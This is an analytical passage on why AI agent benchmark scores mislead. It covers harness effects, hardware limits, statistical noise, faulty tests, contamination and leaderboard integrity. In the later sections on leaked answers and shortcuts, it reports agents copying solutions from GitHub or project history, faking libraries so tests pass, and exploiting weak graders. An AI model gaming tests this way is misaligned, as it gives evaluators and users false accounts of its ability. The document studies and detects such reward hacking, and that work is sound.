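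OpenAI had already found why the harness matters so much by testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

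OpenAI considers the higher scores more realistic because ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different companies, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every API customer can use, as long as the developer reports them and the cost.

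By Chollet's rule, 99.9% is a fair score for Astra with OpenAI's recommended settings, but it is not fair to compare that score with scores from the standard harness. The main table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does this, listing Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions the changed settings. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage. Its later article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, corrects this and gives 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol as the like-for-like result, which is still a very large improvement.

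Even a common harness may suit some models better than others. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. Opus 5's 30.2% may also understate what it can do, since TNW reports that NVIDIA built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter.

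### Harness effects on coding tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but harnesses also change coding scores substantially. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on 350 software repairs. Each combination attempted every task three times, with the same task prompt and a one-hour limit per task. The table shows the average share of tasks each model solved in its worst and best harness.

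| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 points |

All three models scored highest in a harness called Hermes Agent and lowest in one called GenericAgent. DeepSeek beat GLM in all seven harnesses, but GLM scored higher in Hermes Agent than DeepSeek did in GenericAgent, so comparing only those two scores would make GLM look like the better model. GenericAgent was also the cheapest harness, costing $12 to run the whole benchmark with DeepSeek, while Hermes Agent cost $36.

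A harness can change a model's score partly for reasons that have little to do with programming skill. Zheng and colleagues first ran GLM 5.1 in a version of the harness OpenClaw that made the model write out its patch as text. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches, often because of details such as a wrong line number. The model solved 71.2% when it could edit the files directly and the software produced the patch.

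A harness can also suit one model better than another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested two models with coding-specific training on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Devstral-2 scored 34.9% in R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview was trained in. In a minimal harness that was not used to train either model, Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, about twice DeepSWE-preview's 31.4%.

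These effects are relevant to Fugu-Ultra's lead on SWE-Bench Pro, because Sakana ran Fugu-Ultra in mini-SWE-agent but took the worker models' scores from their developers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists SWE-bench Verified scores for three models, both in mini-SWE-agent and in their developers' own setups.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% |
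| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% |

All three did better in the developer's setup. This suggests that the unmatched harnesses made Fugu-Ultra's lead look smaller than it was, but the evidence is weak because it comes from older models on a different benchmark.

### Limits on spending, time and hardware

A tight budget can change a score as much as a harness can, and the $2 limit in Deng and colleagues' test did so. The effect of a time limit depends on how quickly an agent works. The Terminal-Bench team found that leading models rarely ran out of time under the eight-hour limit in version 4.0, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

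The computer that runs the agent's commands also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six hardware settings. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. At the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded that amount, even for a moment. At the most generous, there was no limit, and the same model, with the same harness and tasks, scored 6 points higher.

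Tripling the allowance cut the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not clearly change, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut these errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points. Without a limit, the agent could install large software packages or run demanding tests that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models installed a standard set of data science tools and ran out of memory before they had written any code, while other models used a leaner solution.

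SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving them five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences under 3 points between agents until they know the test setups matched. It has also noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when busy, but it has not measured this effect. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose resource allowances large enough not to affect the scores.

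### Retries and the choice of the best run

Extra attempts can raise a score without any change to the agent. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four, so it must have failed many of the same tasks repeatedly. OpenAI labels both kinds of score clearly, but a reader who compared Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would see a lead of 43 points instead of 32.

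A developer can inflate a score by running a test several times and publishing only the best result, which is hard for readers to notice. If a developer tries six equally good settings and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above the true value on average. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B ten times with identical settings, it averaged 22.3%, but its best run reached 25.2%, almost 3 points higher.

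OpenAI says each score in its Astra announcement is the highest from any reasoning effort setting. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the high setting, while the maximum setting scored 98.6%. Choosing the best setting made little difference here, because all the adapter scores were close to 100%.

Some figures in the announcement also changed after publication. Fable 5.1's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, according to a Fortune investigation that TNW summarizes. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticize the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last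 hours before a launch. He suggests that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

### Could Fugu-Ultra's leads be due to chance?

Even with identical conditions, two equally good systems will rarely get exactly the same score. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the system's true success rate on tasks of the same kind:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

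Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. The formula assumes one run per task and treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger collection. For the difference between two separate scores, the standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The table compares Fugu-Ultra with its best worker model on each benchmark, Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. The calculation assumes that Sakana and Anthropic both used all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Buchanan and colleagues give 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and version 2.1, which they released as a corrected edition, should have the same number.

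| | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra's score (standard error) | 73.7 (1.6) | 82.1 (4.1) |
| Best worker's score (standard error) | 69.2 (1.7) | 78.2 (4.4) |
| Fugu-Ultra's lead | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Standard error of the lead | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Lead divided by its standard error | 1.9 | 0.65 |

Researchers often treat a difference of about two standard errors as evidence of a real effect. If Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 were equally good, a gap of at least 4.5 points in either direction would occur about 6% of the time, so the SWE-Bench Pro result is suggestive but not conclusive. On Terminal-Bench, two equally good systems would differ by at least 3.9 points about half the time, so Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5 is very weak evidence that it is better.

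The assumption of one run per task is probably wrong for Terminal-Bench, because no whole number of successes out of 89 gives 78.2% or 82.1%. If both systems made five attempts at each task, as official entries for version 2.0 had to, the standard error of the lead would be between 2.7 and 6.0 points, depending on how much their results varied from run to run, so the lead would still be at most 1.5 standard errors.

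The calculation also treats the scores as unpaired, even though the systems attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones difficult. Comparing their results task by task would usually give a smaller standard error, which might make the SWE-Bench Pro lead clearer, but it requires each system's result on every task.

These standard errors don't include the effect of different harnesses or hardware. On SWE-Bench Pro, differences in harness may affect scores more than chance does, since changing the harness moved scores by 2 to 11 points in the three comparisons on SWE-bench Verified.

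Chance affects scores more on small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, and OpenAI reports scores of 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. With one run per task, the standard error of that 2.1-point difference is 8.6 points. With five runs per task, it would still be at least 3.9 points, so these scores alone can't establish which model is better.

### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

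Chance affects a score in two ways. The agent may be lucky on a particular run, and the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it. If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the standard error becomes:

SE² = B/n + W/(nK)

B is the variance in the agent's true success rate from one task to another. W measures the luck within tasks. It is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the agent's chance of solving task i. More runs shrink only the W term. With one run, the formula matches the simpler one because B + W = p(1 − p).

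The agent in the earlier example averages 60% because it always solves 40% of the tasks, solves another 40% half the time and never solves the rest. Its variance is 0.10 within tasks (W) and 0.14 between tasks (B). On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points with one run per task and 4.0 with five, and more runs cannot bring it below 3.7. Reducing it further requires more tasks, because repeated runs only give a more precise measure of how well the agent does on these 100, not on others like them. Repetition also can't correct for an unsuitable harness or a faulty grader, because they affect every run.

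Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies by chance when it repeats the same tasks. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses and at two settings, and ran the benchmark ten times for each combination, making 60,000 task attempts in total. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For Devstral-2 in the minimal harness, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, while the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2. Chance variation within tasks therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variance (1.1² / 2.2²), and repeated runs could not remove the rest.

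Repeated runs are still essential for measuring small improvements on a fixed set of tasks. Based on the typical variation they found, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 9 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each, while a 5-point improvement takes only 2.

Scores varied about as much when the randomness in the model's word choice was set to zero, because small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change a word. On one task from the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the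 second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

### Why equal averages can hide different reliability

Suppose two customer service agents each handle 80% of requests correctly. The first has an 80% chance of success on every request. The second always handles four common types of request correctly and always fails on a fifth, equally common type. Pass^5, the chance that five attempts at the same request all succeed, is 33% for the first agent and 80% for the second. A company could send the fifth type of request to its staff and let the second agent handle the rest, but it would not know which of the first agent's requests to check.

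Agents with similar average scores can differ in how consistently they solve tasks. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 that was 18.5 points higher. Devstral-2, with its randomness setting at zero, had a pass@1 of 35.4% and a pass@5 that was 24.9 points higher. Devstral-2's successes were spread over more tasks, so it must have been less consistent on many of them.

A stable average can also hide a lot of variation on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent that used GLM 5.1. Its overall quality score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. It therefore passed 97% of the scenarios at least once (pass@5) but only 47% all five times (pass^5). The researchers picked a mid-range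 model to make such variation visible, so a stronger one might be steadier.

Scores on long tasks that span several programs can vary even more between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third, so which model looked better would depend on the run.

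The broadest recent study of this problem is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each model five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tau-bench airline tasks. The study measures consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averages the results across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04.

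Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but this is not necessarily a strength, since a model that fails a task every time also counts as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score that covers consistency, predictability and resistance to disruptions. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

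Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format. Many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction, which is a concern for customer service because customers phrase the same request in many ways. The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. It also predates the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

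Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer can catch its mistakes. The same agent could be unacceptable for processing refunds without supervision.

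## Faulty tasks, leaked answers and shortcuts

Even a well-run evaluation with many repeats can mismeasure what an agent can do. The task or its tests may be wrong, so that correct work fails or incorrect work passes. The agent may know the answer from its training data or find it online. It may also pass grading without doing the task.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for catching such problems. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. It also covers outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. A third part covers reporting, such as whether developers disclose known flaws and the statistical significance of results. Of ten popular agentic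 benchmarks, seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting.

### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each task. OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks. Epoch AI considered the error rate in the resulting set relatively low.

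In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One task is to make a program read Python's type hints, but its tests call a function named `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check whether two other faults have been repaired.

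OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that a model often failed, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved. If most of the 82 faulty tasks were among them, a better agent could not have scored much higher.

Estimates of how many tasks are faulty in its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, depend on what counts as a fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full benchmark, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, after reviewing 286 that an automated filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks,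 so both may have missed some faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two.

Scale AI's own repair was much more extensive. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, or 66%. For 223 of these, they changed only the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests, and many of those tasks may already have produced correct grades. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a test that required something the instructions never stated, which affected 141 tasks. In one, agents listing the applications on a Mac reported "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, while the test expected "Sample". No system had solved this task, but all five that Dan and colleagues tried did so once the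 instructions stated the expected format.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, had to solve the task from the new instruction alone before the instruction was accepted. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, failing four.

### Tests that accept bad work

Tests can also pass wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and found that wrong solutions could pass 23 of them. One such solution worked only for the 16 database queries in the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had far fewer such tasks, 2 out of 62. These figures don't measure how often agents submit wrong solutions that pass, but some of the work behind Opus 5's 99.4% may be wrong in ways the tests don't detect.

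Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of faults in several other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can reach the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary too little in their inputs | Scores 31 points too high |
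| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked grading model | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a computer) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Score 28 points too low |

The first two rows show how badly a grader can fail, but they don't measure how wrong published scores were. The idle agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, but an agent that tries to help every customer does not automatically get 38 points, because it may change a booking it should have left alone. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence of how wrong real scores were, since they come from rechecking the work of actual systems.

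### Tests of speed

In some benchmarks, the agent must make a program faster, so the grader measures running time, which varies between computers and between runs. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the official solutions to 740 such tasks still met each benchmark's own standard. They ran every solution three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

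| Benchmark | Tasks | Solution faster than the original in all 12 replays | Solution met the benchmark's standard in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

A solution with an independent 95% chance of passing each of the 12 replays would pass all of them only 54% of the time, so many of the 63 GSO tasks that did not pass all 12 may usually work. SWE-Perf has a more serious problem because its typical official solution hardly changed the running time. Its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but even a small variation could hide or reverse such a small improvement, so an agent's score on such a task depends largely on luck.

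### Answers in the training data

Contamination means a model has seen test tasks or their solutions during training. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects and their fixes are public and many AI developers train models on them. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, required a setting called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

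To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them during questioning, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

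The experiment showed that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to their scores. Memory probably helps most when the tests are faulty. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

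### Answers found during the test

An agent can also look up the answer. SWE-Bench Pro originally came with each project's full change history, including the repair the agent was supposed to write. Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model they were training jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. They became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, and they traced the gain to the project history.

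Removing the history doesn't help if the agent can find the same repair on GitHub. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark, blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files. With these changes, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on leaked answers.

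SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocks all network access except the connection to the model. Some agents then made fake versions of missing software libraries. Their patches passed the tests in the environment where the agents had worked but failed in a fresh copy of the project. The benchmark now counts a pass only in a fresh copy.

### How often agents take shortcuts

Reward hacking is when an agent passes a test by exploiting a weakness in it instead of doing the task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models could do this on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) when given only the task description. Agents can also get undeserved passes without trying to. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes passes that came from a weak grader, without enough evidence that the agent had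 deliberately exploited it.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks to find out how often shortcuts affect scores. Their detector, HackDetect, first selects suspicious events from a trace. A language model then decides whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. An empty submission that earns full marks counts even though the agent exploited nothing, but a run in which the agent opens a hidden file without using it does not.

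Shao and colleagues compared the detector's labels with human labels on 53 traces from Frontier Science, an OpenAI set of science problems. People had identified 38 traces in which the agent copied its solution from a published source. The detector found 29 of these, a recall of 0.76. It also wrongly flagged two traces in which the agent had worked out the answer itself, which gives a precision of 0.94 (29 of 31). On a second set of 21 traces, from a machine learning benchmark, all its labels matched the human ones.

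The precision figure depends on how common shortcuts are, and they were very common in the first sample. The detector wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs with genuine solutions. With the same error rates on a benchmark where 5 runs in 100 took shortcuts, it would find about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 16 other runs. Its false alarm rate must be lower on some benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 820 traces in five of the sets, so the accuracy measured on Frontier Science may not apply to the others. The table gives some of the results.

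| Benchmark | Traces examined | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified* | 106 | 21.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro* | 130 | 10.8% |
| Terminal-Bench* | 52 | 7.7% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| Five sets combined | 820 | 0% |

For the benchmarks with an asterisk, Shao and colleagues examined only traces that already looked suspicious, so the rates for all runs are probably lower. The Frontier Science figure covers only successful runs. Its 331 flagged runs are about a third of all 960 attempts on that benchmark. They are also more than three quarters of all flagged traces in the study, so the study's overall rate of 18% mostly reflects this one benchmark.

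Whether a flagged run is a failure of the test depends on what the test is for. In one AutoLab task, an agent asked to find an efficient way to sort a list submitted a published design known to be the best. This is little evidence of whether it can discover new methods, but an employer might be happy with the result.

Shao and colleagues measured inflation by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They could do this in only five cases, and the differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where solutions that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. The largest came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. One of the five was a test the researchers had built to expose a weakness, and two came from another benchmark's developers. These cases show that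 a shortcut can account for most of a score, but we can't use them to estimate how inflated a typical benchmark score is.

### Do the rankings survive?

A common reply is that a faulty benchmark can still rank systems correctly, because every system faces the same faults. This is true in simple cases. If 20% of tasks are impossible and two agents solve 80% and 70% of the rest, they score 64% and 56%. Both scores are too low and the gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the better agent still ranks first.

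Faults in a benchmark can change how agents rank when some benefit from them more than others. Suppose the answers to 30% of tasks are online. Agent B solves 64% of tasks and never looks up an answer. Agent A would solve 60% by itself, but it looks up half of the online answers, which cover 15% of all tasks. It would have failed 40% of those tasks, so it gains 6 points and finishes ahead with 66%.

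Real systems differ by at least this much. With network access, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, while the model that copied solutions from GitHub did so on almost half of the original 731 tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the data company Datacurve found Claude models reading the stored solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in the result.

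Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied answers from the project history. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The new benchmark also has different tasks, so copied answers may explain only part of the change.

Repairs to a single benchmark give cleaner evidence of how faulty tasks affect scores. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Most of the retested systems improved, but by different amounts, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists tight resource limits among the faults, and these would hurt a slow agent more than a fast one. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhu and colleagues report that weak tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries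 in the wrong position.

The scoring formula can also change how systems rank. Eight systems appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but Chen and colleagues found that the formula matters too. In SWE-fficiency, a system's ten worst tasks, out of 498, account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. Limiting the penalty for very slow results reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs.

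Combined systems have more chances to benefit from a leak. If each of five workers has an independent 5% chance of finding a published solution, there is a 23% chance that at least one finds it. The orchestrator still has to choose that worker's answer, but a published solution will probably pass any check the orchestrator runs. A pool of models from several companies is also more likely to include one that was trained on the task. Web search adds to the risk. OpenRouter discovered that its panels had come across the DRACO grading criteria this way.

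Fugu-Ultra's 4.5-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the original SWE-Bench Pro is about 33 tasks, and OpenAI considers 200 or more of the benchmark's tasks broken. A modest difference in how the faults affected the two systems could account for the whole lead. This doesn't mean that Fugu-Ultra took shortcuts, and the faults could also have lowered its score.

The harness can also make a difference. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* describes an agent from ForgeCode that starts each task by writing a file of notes. In several runs, it copied the solution from the internet into this file, and the Terminal-Bench team changed those results to zero. The team treats this differently from cheating by the people who submit an agent. It removed OpenBlock's OB-1 from the leaderboard because the program contained encrypted solutions, and the company later apologized.

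### What repairs cost

Careful repair takes a lot of skilled labor. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review 200 suspect tasks, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task, and wrong solutions can still pass many of the tests. Repair can also leave a benchmark of little use for comparing the best systems. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, which no longer has the impossible tasks, Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these do not clearly separate the top four systems.

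Blocking internet access prevents agents from looking up answers, but also from reading documentation, as a programmer normally would. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a compromise in which agents may go online to install software or read manuals, but a language model reviews every successful Terminal-Bench run. If the agent looked up the task's solution, the run scores zero. This requires an extra review of each successful run, and the reviewing model can make mistakes, as HackDetect did.

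Keeping tasks private keeps them out of training data and web search results. Artificial Analysis now uses 132 unreleased tasks from the company Cognition for a third of its coding index. OpenAI also favors private tasks, written by experts and marked by trained reviewers, though it calls this approach resource-intensive. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for faults the way they did with SWE-Bench Pro.

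New tasks give models less time to learn the answers, but they make progress harder to measure. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its coding index between May and November 2026, and changed the tasks or the scoring each time. A higher score on a later version may reflect a better agent, easier tasks or more lenient scoring, and to tell whether the agent improved, someone has to run the old agent on the new version too.

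## How outside evaluators check a performance claim

When a company publishes a score, outsiders can check it only as far as their access allows. The table lists the main methods, roughly in order of the access they need.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | The system's published answers | Grading errors and margins of error | Whether the original runs were fair |
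| Running the test again | A public account | Whether the score holds under other conditions | Whether the system had learned the answers |
| Held-out tasks | A public account and private tasks | Whether the system can solve tasks it has not seen | Whether the private tasks are sound |
| Reading traces | Full records of the runs | How the agent succeeded or failed | Anything the records leave out |
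| Timing people | Experts who do the same tasks | How long the tasks take people | Performance on other kinds of work |
| Working inside the company | The company's permission | Claims about unreleased models and internal use | Whether other experts would agree |

### Regrading published answers

Regrading doesn't require running the system, but it can change which system comes first. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Fable 5 with teams made of copies of a single cheaper model. In each team, a manager writes a plan and hands out one task at a time. A fresh copy of the model carries out each task, then updates shared notes and a draft program. If the problem comes with sample tests that the harness can run, a failed test forces another round, up to a limit of ten.

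The teams made five attempts at each of the 100 newest hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. Fable also made five attempts per problem, but each attempt was a single call to the model. Gao and colleagues found two faults in the LiveCodeBench grader and regraded the answers.

| System | Original grader | Corrected grader | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
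| Fable 5, single call | 87.4% | 90.4% | $61.11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, single call | 78.8% | 84.2% | $2.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, team | 87.4% | 93.0% | $5.76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, team | 84.4% | 92.4% | $47.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, team | 72.6% | 88.0% | $11.71 |

Under the original grader, the Flash-Next team tied with Fable and the 27B team trailed it by 3 points. Correcting two faults in the grader put both teams ahead. The first fault affected programs that used a particular command to read their input line by line. The grader gave them the first line every time, so most of them failed. Fable never used this command and gained nothing from the repair, while the Terra team gained 12.6 points. The grader also accepted only one answer to each of four problems that have several right answers.

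The corrections seem fair because Gao and colleagues applied them to every system, and they published all the answers, so anyone can check the corrections. Sakana, by contrast, repaired the LiveCodeBench grader for Fugu but took the worker models' scores from Vals AI. If Sakana repaired the same fault as Gao and colleagues, some of Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5 on that benchmark may come from the repair, because the two GPT models that Gao and colleagues tested lost more points to this fault than any other model did.

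Neither Qwen team's lead over Fable is statistically significant. The evidence better supports the claim that the Flash-Next team roughly matched single calls to Fable at 9% of the cost. The 27B team saved much less, at 78% of the cost.

Regrading can't correct for unequal conditions in the original runs. Fable had one call per attempt and no sample tests, while the teams had up to ten rounds and could test their drafts on 73 of the 100 problems. Because of the cost, Gao and colleagues did not try a team of Fable copies. Fable might have gained from teaming too, since an earlier version of their method raised Claude Opus 5 from 88% to 95%, though with only one attempt per problem.

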